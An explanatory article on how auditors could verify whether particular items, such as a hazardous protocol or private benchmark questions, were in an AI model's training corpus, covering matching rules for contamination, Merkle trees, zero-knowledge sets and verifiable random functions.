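# Verifying whether specific data was in an AI model's training set

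## The question, the parties and what a full answer requires

Verifying training data means establishing, with evidence an outsider can check, whether a particular piece of data was used to train an AI model. The developer, the party that trains the model, can look up the answer in its own records, but the auditor, the party that asks, usually cannot because developers rarely show anyone the corpus, which is all the data used in every phase of training. An auditor may be a regulator, an evaluator, an expert working for a court, or an author who suspects that a model learned from their books. Cryptography offers an option between full disclosure and taking the developer's word. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of the corpus and can later prove, without showing the rest, whether a given item was in it. An item can be a document, a passage, a benchmark question or an image.

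Suppose an auditor has a hazardous virology protocol, laboratory instructions that could help someone make a dangerous virus, and wants to know whether a new model was trained on it. Some developers try to filter out such texts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter in which a blocklist flags suspect documents and a machine-learning classifier then judges the flagged ones. But modern training datasets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, and a filter can miss one. The auditor also cannot safely e-mail the protocol to the developer's staff to have them check, because every extra copy is a risk.

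An evaluator with a private benchmark of 500 questions has a similar difficulty. The benchmark measures ability only if the model has not already seen the questions. If a model can answer half of all unfamiliar questions and has memorised 100 of the 500, its score rises from 50 to 60 percent, and the evaluator cannot tell why from the score alone. Sending the questions to the developer would spoil the benchmark, because the next model could be trained on them. Published information does not help much either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

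### How data reaches a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) traces the supply of data from the people who write it to the companies that train on it. Aggregators such as Common Crawl collect pages by crawling the web, and developers also buy or license material. The developer's staff then filter out spam, broken pages and unwanted topics, and remove repeated copies of the same text (deduplication).

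The remaining data goes into pre-training, in which the model processes up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Fine-tuning then trains the model on much smaller sets of examples that show it how to answer questions or follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model writes much of the text used in this phase, so that text does not exist until training is under way.

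An item can enter at any of these points. The virology protocol would most likely arrive with the web crawl. A benchmark question could also come from the crawl, or from fine-tuning examples that a contractor wrote, or from the reinforcement learning tasks. A "no" that covers only the pre-training data doesn't rule out the later stages. Some systems also retrieve documents while answering a user, so a model can quote a text that was never in its training data.

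### Why developers keep the corpus secret

The reason developers give most openly is commercial. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has sued to block a California law that requires public summaries of training data. xAI contends that developers invest heavily in finding good data sources that their competitors are not using, and in keeping those sources secret, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary of the complaint (2026). Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as calling such datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI has since argued that even a partial account of its sources could alert rivals to them, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI. In March 2026 the court accepted that datasets could hypothetically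 be trade secrets but found xAI's pleading too general to show that its own were, according to the Chambers legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

Legal exposure is probably a second reason, though developers have less reason to say so. Plaintiffs can use a list of sources as evidence, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. In their index, training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. The average overall transparency score was about 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not strictly comparable because the index changed its indicators and its list of companies.

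### Four conditions for a full answer

A "yes" or "no" about an item deserves full confidence only if all of these hold:

1. The developer fixed the corpus before the auditor asked the question.
2. The answer is correct for that corpus.
3. Neither side learns more than it should.
4. That corpus, and nothing more, produced the model.

A developer has to fix the contents of the training corpus before hearing the question. Otherwise, it could delete the item and then answer truthfully about what was left. The contents need not be fixed before training, which matters for reinforcement learning, where part of the data appears only during the run.

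A correct "yes" is easier to demonstrate than a correct "no". A developer can show that an item is in the corpus by pointing to its place there. To show that an item is absent, the developer has to support a claim about the whole corpus without disclosing all of it.

Both the developer and the auditor have information to protect. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, describes a "copy problem" in which whoever receives information gains control over its use, and usually no technical barrier stops them from passing it on. The developer has this worry about the corpus, and the auditor has it about the protocol or the 500 questions. The answers also reveal information, because an auditor with unlimited questions could submit pages from one website after another and slowly map the developer's sources,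 which xAI wants to keep from rivals. The parties therefore have to agree on how much each side should learn, including how many questions the auditor may ask.

The last condition, the link to the model, is the hardest to meet. Cryptographers have long had tools that can fix the contents of a dataset and answer questions about it privately, but showing that a particular training run used exactly that dataset is a different kind of task. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, explains that proving facts about training is much harder than proving facts about a finished model's output because training runs for a long time, each step depends on the steps before it, randomness is often involved, and the computation is orders of magnitude more complex.

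### Hashes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, whether one word or a whole library, into a string of 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share one. Changing one character or adding a space gives an entirely different hash.

A driver's licence is a simple example, which Bluemke and colleagues also use. A guest at a bar has to show that they are old enough to drink, but the card also gives the barman their name, address and height. Suppose the guest wants to commit to their date of birth without revealing it. Publishing a hash of the date would commit them to it but hide very little, because the past hundred years contain only about 36,500 dates and a laptop can quickly hash them all to find the match. The guest therefore adds a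 long random string to the date and publishes the hash of the two together.

That published value is a commitment. The commitment is "hiding" because the barman cannot try every possible random string, and "binding" because the guest cannot later find a different date and string that give the same value. To open it, the guest hands over the date and the string, and the barman recomputes the hash to check that it matches. The random string matters for a corpus too, because web pages are public. If a developer published a plain hash of every document, anyone could hash a page and check whether it was on the list.

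Opening the commitment would still reveal the date. With a zero-knowledge proof, the guest can instead convince the barman that the committed date is far enough in the past without revealing anything else about it. *zkSBOM* (2026), a paper on sharing lists of software components privately, gives the three properties such a proof must have. Completeness means that an honest prover always convinces an honest verifier. Soundness means that a lying prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero-knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

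For training data, the corpus takes the place of the date, and the statement is that an item is or is not in the corpus. Much of this relies on two constructions. A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes whose single top value commits to every item below it. A zero-knowledge set is a commitment that lets its holder prove that an item is present or absent without revealing anything about the other items.

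In the example, the proof covers only the date in the commitment, and the guest could have committed to a false one. A real licence addresses this problem because a public authority checked the date before issuing the card. No comparable authority watches a developer assemble a corpus and train on it, so a developer can give a valid proof about a corpus it did not train on.

### Where the problem came from

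The question entered AI governance through proposals to police large training runs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how a government could check that a company or another state was following agreed rules on training, such as whether a model's training text could include code for cyberattacks. In Shavit's design, AI chips would occasionally log snapshots of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a training transcript, a record of the run's data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would at first receive only hashes of the transcript. The developer would later supply the transcript itself inside an isolated computing cluster that both sides trusted, so inspectors could check it without seeing the raw data. Shavit left open how to prove that a transcript was genuine, and acknowledged that a company could publish hashed transcripts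 and still have trained other models in secret. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) then defined the narrower problem of proof of training data, which is to convince a verifier of the data that produced a given set of weights. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) included in their research agenda both how to verify that a model was trained on a dataset and how to verify that it was not. They observe that finding a dataset clean is not enough, because the developer may have trained on a different one, and they leave proof of non-use to future research.

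### False "no" and false "yes"

If the commitment and the proofs work perfectly, a dishonest developer can't lie about what the commitment contains and has to falsify the commitment itself. For a false "no" about the virology protocol, the developer trains on the protocol but leaves it out of the commitment. For a false "yes", the developer includes an item in the commitment that the model never trained on. Choi and colleagues call the first data addition and the second data subtraction. The names describe how the actual training data differs from the declared data, so leaving a trained-on item out of the commitment counts as addition.

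The motives for a false "no" and a false "yes" also differ. A developer that has broken a rule on training data wants to hide the offending items, and will risk lying if the chance of getting caught seems small. In both the virology and the benchmark case, the developer is therefore tempted to answer "no". The auditor can mostly trust a "yes" in these cases, because it is an admission against the developer's own interest. A developer benefits from a false "yes" when the data would reflect well on it, such as examples meant to make a model safer. It can also use a false "yes" to hide training on undeclared items, by skipping the same number of declared ones so that the amount of data in the run still looks right.

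A false "no" is also harder for an auditor to catch than a false "yes". The auditor can test a "yes" by looking for signs that training used the named item, but testing a "no" requires ruling out everything that might have entered the run from outside the commitment. An auditor who holds the item can probe the finished model for traces of it, but finding none does not prove that training never used it.

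Small amounts of data are even harder to detect. Choi and colleagues could detect undeclared data by re-running the affected part of training, but they concede that their checks would miss a modest amount confined to a few parts of the run. The smallest addition they simulated was 5 percent of one segment of a small model's training, or roughly 25 million tokens. At 100 tokens a question, the evaluator's whole benchmark is 50,000 tokens, about a five-hundredth of that, and the virology protocol might be shorter still.

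## Defining the item: exact copies, fragments and rewritten text

Commitments and proofs work on exact strings of data, so the developer and the auditor first have to agree on what counts as a match. A web page could contain a benchmark question word for word, with a typing error, in part, paraphrased or in Chinese, and the matching rule determines which of these count. If the rule misses paraphrases, a developer can give a valid proof that a question is absent even though the model trained on a close paraphrase of it.

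One question from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, is enough to compare the rules. It begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the task is to calculate her daily income. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a reworded version that begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and keeps all the numbers.

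The parties also have to agree on how much of a test problem counts as the item. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, distinguish training on a test's text from training on its answers as well, which they consider far more harmful. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes splitting each benchmark item into question, answer and any accompanying passage, so that a document containing only the question gets a lower match score than one containing all the parts.

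### Identical bytes and canonical form

Under the strictest rule, an item is present only if the corpus contains exactly the same bytes. Hashes are well suited to checking this, but the rule misses copies with even tiny differences. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the developer's copy of the duck question has a curly apostrophe in "Janet's" and the auditor's copy has a straight one, the hashes will not match and the developer will truthfully answer "no". The same happens if the developer hashes whole web pages and the question is on a page with twenty others.

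To deal with the trivial differences, both sides convert the item to a canonical form, an agreed version with fixed encoding, spacing and case, before hashing it. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, gives a typical recipe: convert the text to a standard Unicode form called NFKC, put it in lower case, split it into words and drop very common ones such as "the". NFKC turns full-width digits into ordinary ones, but it leaves curly and straight apostrophes distinct and does not remove invisible zero-width characters, so the recipe needs extra steps for those.

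Cleaning can also remove information that matters. Converting text to lower case is harmless in a word problem but can merge two different variables in a program, and a filter for common words can remove all of "to be or not to be". Even after cleaning, changing the 16 eggs to 20 produces a different canonical form and, again, an unrelated hash.

### Shared runs of words

Most developers who check for benchmark questions look for a shared run of n consecutive words or tokens, called an n-gram. The duck question has 52 words and 40 overlapping runs of 13 words. Changing 16 to 20 breaks the four runs that include the number and leaves 36 intact, so a search for any shared 13-word run still finds the question.

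Four small edits to the problem about Janet's eggs are enough to avoid a 13-word match. If "eats" becomes "has", "every day" becomes "each day" in the part about baking, "for $2" becomes "at $2", and "make" becomes "earn", the longest run shared with the original is 12 words. A rule that requires a run of 12 words or fewer would still match. The version by Yang and colleagues shares no run longer than four words with the original.

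Hashes can support this rule if the developer hashes every run in the corpus, which multiplies the number of hashes. One matching run is enough for a "yes", but a "no" requires proof that all 40 runs are absent.

The match rate depends heavily on n, the number of consecutive words or symbols that must match. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 800 test problems drawn from research papers with an archive of papers ending in March 2023. Problems from later papers could not match their own source, so any match had to come from common phrasing or a related paper. Of these later problems, 64.5 percent shared a run of 8 words or symbols with the archive, 23.6 percent shared a run of 10, and 3.1 percent shared a run of 13. Requiring longer runs reduces accidental matches, but copied text then needs fewer edits to avoid detection.

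Developers have not agreed on how long a matching run of text must be to count as overlap. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) collects the rules disclosed for nine models, with run lengths from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. *K2-Horizon* used 8 tokens, and a token is often shorter than a word. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that published overlap figures for GPT-3 and for the web corpus C4 are not directly comparable, because the two analyses used different run lengths and cleaning steps. Two developers who both report no overlap may therefore have ruled out different things.

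A model may still be able to reproduce a text that an n-gram rule correctly classes as absent from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and looked for 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, completed about 152,000 passages. They then deleted these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

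When the researchers deleted only exact copies of the passages, the new models could still complete up to 40 percent of them. That fell to about 1 percent when the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared at least five tokens in a row with a passage. They searched the original data for a random sample of the passages the models could still complete and found near-copies of all of them. Under the strictest filter, the passages the models could still complete were more predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

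These models were small by current standards, but the result matters for the virology protocol. The auditor cares about what the model can reproduce. A developer could truthfully prove that the corpus contains no 50-token run of the protocol, even though the model can reproduce it after training on slightly different copies. Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer could cause this deliberately by fine-tuning on altered versions of a text that share no run of the chosen length with the original.

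### Near-duplicates

A near-duplicate rule compares whole documents, usually by their Jaccard similarity. This is the number of distinct short word sequences, say of three words, that appear in both documents, divided by the number that appear in either. The score ranges from 0 for texts that share no sequences to 1 for identical texts.

Comparing every pair of documents this way would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each three-word run into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their distinct runs, and the two documents have the same minimum only if that run is in both. The chance that the minimums match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. Developers repeat this with many hash functions and use the fraction of matching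 minimums to estimate the similarity. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which documents a Somali web corpus, uses 64 functions, which gives a standard error of √(J(1−J)/64), or about 0.06 when the true similarity J is 0.5.

The following table applies the rules so far to the duck question, ignoring case and punctuation everywhere except in the column for identical bytes.

| Version of the question | Identical bytes | Same canonical form | 13-word runs left, of 40 | Jaccard similarity, 3-word runs |
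|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | yes | yes | 40 | 1.00 |
| Curly apostrophe | no | yes | 40 | 1.00 |
| 16 eggs changed to 20 | no | no | 36 | 0.88 |
| Four small word changes | no | no | 0 | 0.60 |
| Rewording by Yang and colleagues | no | no | 0 | 0.05 |
| Chinese translation | no | no | 0 | 0 |

Whether the version with four word changes counts as a duplicate depends on the similarity threshold. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) and *SomaliWeb v1* both used 0.8, which would treat the edited question as a new text. *Zyda* (2024), which describes a training dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens, tried both 0.8 and 0.4 and found that the lower threshold caught a different kind of duplicate, including copies in different formats.

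Near-duplicate rules work poorly when a short item is inside a long document. If a 2,000-word page contains the duck question word for word, the similarity between the page and the question is only about 0.02. Containment, the share of the item's runs that appear in the document, is a better measure for short items.

Hashes can only partly support near-duplicate matching. *SomaliWeb v1* groups the 64 minimums into 16 bands of four and compares two documents only if they share all four minimums in at least one band. By its formula, the question with four word changes would have an 89 percent chance of passing this first step, and the full rewording would have a chance of about 1 in 8,000. A developer could in principle commit to the bands and prove that none of an item's bands occurs in the corpus. But this would only make it probable that the corpus contains no near-duplicate, and someone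 would still have to check any match against the text.

### Reworded items

Some search tools can find matches even when individual words have changed. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens for 2,564 benchmark questions. Exact matching of 10-token runs flagged 338 of them. Their tolerant search flagged 36 more, of which a manual check confirmed 29. Of these 29, 18 had small changes in wording or punctuation, such as an added comma, and 11 had different numbers. A good canonical form would have caught some of the 18 without a tolerant search.

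Fully reworded test questions are harder to detect, and training on them still raises a model's score. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and its score rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent. The same method raised its GSM8K score from 28.7 to 95.3 percent. In their tests of detection methods on MMLU questions from three subjects, a search for matching 10-unit sequences (10-grams) found none of the reworded questions. But they trained the model on the reworded MMLU test 16 times, far more exposure than a stray copy on the web would give.

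Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", meaning training examples that teach a model how to solve a test question even if the wording differs. They searched 1 percent of the pre-training data and all the post-training data. They found at least one duplicate for 76 percent of the problems they tested from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The 13-gram rule used for GPT-3 would have removed 6.09 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10 percent of the MBPP ones.

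They then fine-tuned three models on data with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 logic puzzles per 10,000 examples, which they estimated to be the natural rate. These models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on other puzzles from the same benchmark than versions trained on clean data. This is better evidence than the 2023 experiment, though the duplicates together made up 5 percent of the training examples, and part of the gap for one model arose because its clean version got worse.

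The 100 percent figure for MBPP does not mean that the whole test leaked, because in 43 percent of the duplicates the two problems have different statements and share only the method of solution. The same is true of 63 percent of the CodeForces duplicates. One published example pairs an exercise on the volume of a sphere with a one-line function in another programming language. If an auditor used a definition this broad, nearly every developer would have to answer "yes" when asked about nearly every simple coding question, and the answer would no longer be informative.

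Hashes cannot support a semantic rule. The usual method computes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and then has a language model judge the closest pairs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a current version, which shortlists candidates by both shared runs and embeddings and then has a model classify each as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or a harmless resemblance. Hashing the embeddings would not help, because two similar embeddings have unrelated hashes. A semantic check therefore requires a person or program with access to both the item and the corpus text. The language model also makes mistakes, and the one that Spiesberger and colleagues used missed 30 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

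### Translated items

Searching for matching text can miss translated copies. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe a small model that screens messages to chatbots for attack prompts. In September 2026 they published an audit that looked for exact matches and shared runs of words between the model's training corpus and the tests they had used to score it. At least 27.1 percent of the Russian set of attack prompts overlapped with the corpus, because the developers had used the collection it came from as training data. The English test set is a translation of the same 4,417 items, but its measured overlap was 0.07 percent, or about three items.

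The developers warn that the low figure does not show that the English test is independent of training. They did not measure how much the Russian copies helped the model in English, but other experiments suggest that the effect can be large. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), Yao, Zhuang and colleagues trained models on translated test sets and found that scores rose but existing detection methods did not detect the contamination. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that training on Arabic versions of MMLU questions raised the English scores of all four models tested.

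An auditor could translate the duck question and ask about it in each language, but a sentence has many correct translations, so the auditor's version would rarely match the one in the corpus. Checking any originals that the developer has kept helps more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training models to reason in Greek, compared the English originals of its training questions with its English tests. The study also shows that a suitable rule fails if it isn't applied to the right data. Its script had skipped one source on the assumption that it was used only for testing, and 175 of 450 logic questions turned out to share a 13-word run with the training data.

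### Harmless matches

Loose matching rules flag texts unrelated to the item. A safety warning in the virology protocol may appear word for word in thousands of ordinary laboratory manuals, and a news article may quote one sentence from a book that the corpus does not contain. The largest groups of near-duplicates in *Zyda* were mostly short low-quality pages or widely copied texts such as licence agreements and advertisements. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that match because both have the same answer options, such as "True, True" and "False, False". Oblakov and colleagues replaced an early rule based on runs of four characters because it would have removed 92 to 96 percent of the candidate training data.

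Developers reduce such matches by ignoring standard phrases or giving them less weight. *MixtureVitae* filters out boilerplate and exam instructions before matching, and *K2-Horizon* gives more weight to rare runs than to common ones. In an audit, however, a developer could try to hide an item by adding its phrases to the list of ignored phrases, so the list has to be part of the agreed rule.

### Who should fix the rule, and when

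A developer cleaning its own data can adjust the matching rule as it goes. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes tuning the match score by looking through many examples, a reasonable way to balance missed copies against harmless matches. In an audit, a developer with the same freedom could choose a minimum run length that the item just fails to meet after learning which item is being checked, and an auditor could shorten the run until something matched.

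The parties therefore need to settle the rule before the auditor asks anything. If they rely on hashes, they need to settle it before the developer commits to the corpus, because a developer that has hashed only whole documents cannot later prove anything about 13-word runs without going back to the text and making a new commitment.

Li and colleagues also decided in advance which problems would count as clean, fixed the run length before comparing any scores, and published the result for each problem at every length they had tried. HiveTraceLab's filtering was less consistent. Oblakov and colleagues report that some stages of building the corpus dropped any text with more than 50 percent overlap, while the stage that supplied most of the data dropped only exact copies of whole messages. One English test set that they had screened against still showed 21.3 percent overlap.

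A regulator or standards body would be a better choice to write the rule than either side, since both have an interest in the outcome. The rule would have to specify the canonical form, the unit of comparison, the run length or threshold, the ignored phrases and the languages. Sainz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no agreed way to measure overlap. The rules that developers have disclosed since then vary, which suggests that there still isn't one.

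If the matching rule is fixed and public, a dishonest developer knows exactly how much rewording is enough to avoid a match. Using several rules at once makes evasion harder. The developer could answer separately for whole documents, runs of 13 words and runs of 8, and the auditor could reserve semantic checks for a small number of important items. The developer should then state the rule behind each "no", for example "no run of 8 or more words from this question, in this canonical form, is in the committed corpus".

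## Committing to a corpus and proving presence or absence

Once the parties have agreed on a matching rule, the developer can turn the corpus into a list of items in canonical form and commit to it with a Merkle tree. The developer publishes one short value, and the auditor can check a single item against it using a few extra hashes. A single hash of the whole list would also fix its contents, but the developer would have to reveal the whole list to answer a question about one item.

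### The Merkle tree

If a corpus has eight items, for example, the developer hashes each item to get h1 to h8 and then hashes these in pairs, so that h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 joined together, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4, and so on. Hashing the four results in pairs gives h1234 and h5678, and hashing those two gives the root, which the developer publishes. With SHA-256, the root is 32 bytes long however large the corpus is.

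Suppose the virology protocol is item 3. The inclusion proof consists of the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes their own copy of the protocol to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the published root, the protocol is in the tree. To fake the proof, the developer would need two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly find.

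Doubling the corpus adds one hash to the proof. For 10 billion items, the proof is 34 hashes, or about 1.1 kB. If the parties have agreed to match 13-word runs and the corpus contains 10 trillion of them, the proof is 44 hashes, or 1.4 kB.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), an early proposal for committing to training data from Germany's federal information security office, describes a hash tree over the data with a digitally signed root. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds each example's source, licence and preprocessing record to the hashed data. A developer that recorded a book as unlicensed could then not relabel it as licensed after a lawsuit without changing the hash.

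### Why absence requires an order

A developer cannot use the eight-item tree to prove that an item is absent. If an auditor asks whether a benchmark question is in the corpus, the developer could open position 3 and show a recipe, but the question might be at any of the other seven positions. The developer would have to open all eight to rule it out, which for a real corpus would mean disclosing all of it.

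If the leaves are sorted by hash, the developer can prove that an item is absent by giving inclusion proofs for the two neighbouring leaves its hash would fall between. This is called an exclusion proof. Suppose the eight hashes, shortened to two digits, are 07, 15, 28, 41, 58, 66, 83 and 94, and the benchmark question hashes to 50. The developer gives inclusion proofs for 41 and 58. Their paths show that they are at positions 4 and 5, so no leaf lies between them and 50 is not in the tree.

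This works only if the developer sorted the tree. A dishonest developer could put 50 at the end, after 94, and leave 41 and 58 next to each other. It could then show one auditor the two neighbours to prove that the question is absent, and show another the misplaced leaf to prove that it is present.

The proof also reveals information about the neighbours. The auditor sees only their hashes, but much of a corpus comes from public web pages, and anyone can hash a copy of Common Crawl and look for 41 and 58 in the results. An auditor could submit random strings, collect two neighbours each time and gradually learn which public pages the developer used.

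### A fixed position for every item

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) describes a zero-knowledge set for training data that avoids both weaknesses. The developer calculates each item's position in the tree from the item itself, so an item has only one possible position. The calculation also uses a secret key, so outsiders cannot work out which item belongs at a given position.

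Each position is a string of bits, usually 256, that gives the route down from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right. This structure is a prefix tree, because all the items below a given node have positions that begin with the same bits. Meiklejohn and colleagues use a version called a Patricia tree, which keeps the paths short by skipping any stretch of the route without a fork.

Suppose positions are four bits long and the corpus has items at 0010, 0111, 1001 and 1100. The root forks into a branch for positions that begin with 0 and a branch for positions that begin with 1, and the second branch forks into 1001 and 1100. If the auditor's benchmark question has position 1010, it could only be in the second branch. The developer shows the fork in that branch, with its path to the root, and the auditor sees that it leads only to 1001 and 1100, so the question is absent. The developer cannot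 hide a third item there because the hash of each fork covers the shared prefix and both children's labels and hashes.

### The verifiable random function

The secret positions come from a verifiable random function (VRF). An internet draft by Goldberg describes a VRF as the public-key version of a keyed hash. Only the holder of the private key can compute the hash, but anyone with the public key can check it.

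The VRF that Meiklejohn and colleagues chose works in a mathematical group where raising a number to a power is easy and recovering the exponent is infeasible. The developer picks a secret exponent sk and publishes pk = g^sk, where g is a fixed public element of the group. For an item x, the value of the function is

y = H1(x)^sk,

where H1 is a hash function whose outputs are elements of the group. Without sk, y looks random, even to someone who has seen the values for many other items. There is also only one correct y for each x and pk, so the developer cannot move an item by choosing a more convenient value.

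The developer still has to show that y is correct without revealing sk. It picks a random number k and computes

s = H2(x, pk, y, g^k, H1(x)^k) and t = k − s·sk,

where H2 is another hash function, and sends s and t to the auditor. The auditor computes g^t·pk^s and H1(x)^t·y^s. If pk and y were made with the same exponent, the terms containing sk cancel and leave g^k and H1(x)^k. Putting these back into H2 then gives s again, and the auditor accepts y.

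### Commit, Query and Verify

To commit to a corpus, the developer:

1. generates the secret key sk and the public key pk;
2. computes y = H1(D)^sk for each item D and takes the hash H(y) as the item's position;
3. picks a fresh random string r for each item and places the hash H(D, r) at that position;
4. builds the prefix tree and publishes its root together with pk.

The developer keeps the secret key, the items, the random strings and the tree. When an auditor asks about an item D, the developer:

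1. computes y and the pair (s, t) that shows y is correct;
2. looks up the position H(y);
3. answers "yes" with an inclusion proof if there is a leaf at that position, or "no" with an exclusion proof if there is not.

To verify the answer, the auditor:

1. uses s and t to check y against D and pk;
2. hashes y to get the position;
3. for a "yes", checks the inclusion proof for that position against the published root, and for a "no", checks the exclusion proof.

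The auditor accepts the answer only if the checks of y and the tree both succeed. The developer cannot prove both "yes" and "no" for the same item, because the item has one valid y and therefore one position, and the root fixes whether that position is occupied. With a "yes", the developer can also send r, so the auditor can recompute H(D, r) and confirm that the leaf contains the item.

These steps differ from the published pseudocode, which appears to swap the two cases in Verify. Query returns 1 for an item that is in the set, but Verify runs the inclusion check when the response is 0. Software that followed the pseudocode literally would reject honest answers and accept a "no" accompanied by a proof of presence. The published Query also uses y as the position, although Commit uses H(y).

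The third difference is that the published formula for s in the VRF leaves out y and pk. A developer could exploit this to give a false "no" by picking two different numbers a and b, computing s = H2(x, g^a, H1(x)^b) and t = a − s·sk, and solving for a y that passes the check. The solution is H1(x) raised to the power sk + (b − a)/s, which is the wrong value and almost certainly leads to an empty position. Including y in the hash prevents this, because the developer must then choose y before learning s.

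A set also doesn't record repetition. Ten copies of a benchmark question have the same position and produce one leaf. Unless the developer records a count in the leaf, a "yes" doesn't show whether the question appeared once in a web crawl or the developer trained on it many times.

### What an answer still reveals

The exclusion proof in the four-bit example shows the auditor that there are items at 1001 and 1100. If the positions were plain hashes, anyone could calculate the position of every page in a web crawl and see which pages match. With 256-bit positions, a match would make it practically certain that the page is in the corpus. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) describes this attack on a directory of usernames, where an attacker hashes many possible names offline and looks for one that fits an exposed position. With a VRF, nobody can calculate a page's position without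 sk, so an outsider can test a guess only by asking the developer, who can limit the number of questions.

The random string r hides the contents of neighbouring leaves, just as it hid the guest's date of birth in the licence example.

The auditor learns whether the item is in the corpus and can recognise its position in later proofs. The length of the path also reveals roughly how many items there are, since each doubling of the corpus adds about one step. Melara and colleagues hide the size of their directory by adding dummy entries that outsiders cannot tell from real ones, so an observer learns only an upper limit. A developer could do the same, but the tree would be larger.

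All of this protection depends on the secret key. If someone steals it, they can calculate the position of any page and compare it with every proof they have collected. *Rotatable Zero Knowledge Sets* (Chen, Dodis and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to replace the key. The developer rebuilds the tree under the new key and proves that the old and new trees contain the same items. This protects items added afterwards, but not those the thief could already identify.

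The scheme doesn't keep the auditor's item private from the developer, because only the developer can compute y and needs the item to do so. That is acceptable for a published novel but not for the virology protocol or the private benchmark, which call for private set intersection.

### Where the design comes from

In *Zero-Knowledge Sets* (2003), Micali, Rabin and Kilian pursued the stricter goal of proving presence or absence without revealing anything else, including the size of the set. After ten proofs of presence, an observer should know only that the set has at least ten members.

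Their tree has a possible leaf for every hash value, far too many to build. The prover therefore builds only the branches that lead to real items and covers the rest with fake commitments, which it can later open to any value. If someone asks about a missing item, the prover creates the branch that leads to its empty leaf and opens the fake commitment to match. Every proof covers the full depth of the tree, so its length reveals nothing. The prover cannot use fake commitments to deny a real item, because a proof of presence also shows that the commitments along the path are genuine. Chase, Healy and colleagues (2009), in *Mercurial Commitments with Applications to Zero-Knowledge Sets*, later identified these commitments as a general type and named them mercurial commitments.

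Hiding the size takes a lot of computation. Micali and colleagues need up to 2k modular exponentiations for each item, where k is the security parameter, or up to 512 when k is 256. The VRF requires only one exponentiation to compute each item's value of y. For a corpus of billions of items, it seems reasonable to reveal the approximate size in order to avoid the extra computation.

The more efficient design came from encrypted messaging. A messaging app gets a contact's public key from the company's server, and a dishonest server could supply a false key and read the messages. Key-transparency systems make the server commit to its directory, so users can check that they all see the same keys. *CONIKS* combined a prefix tree with secret positions and randomised leaves. *SEEMless* (2019) built on it, and Meiklejohn and colleagues simplified the *SEEMless* design for a corpus that does not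 change. WhatsApp, which has about two billion users, now uses a system of this family, which is good evidence that the data structure can work with billions of entries. In tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds.

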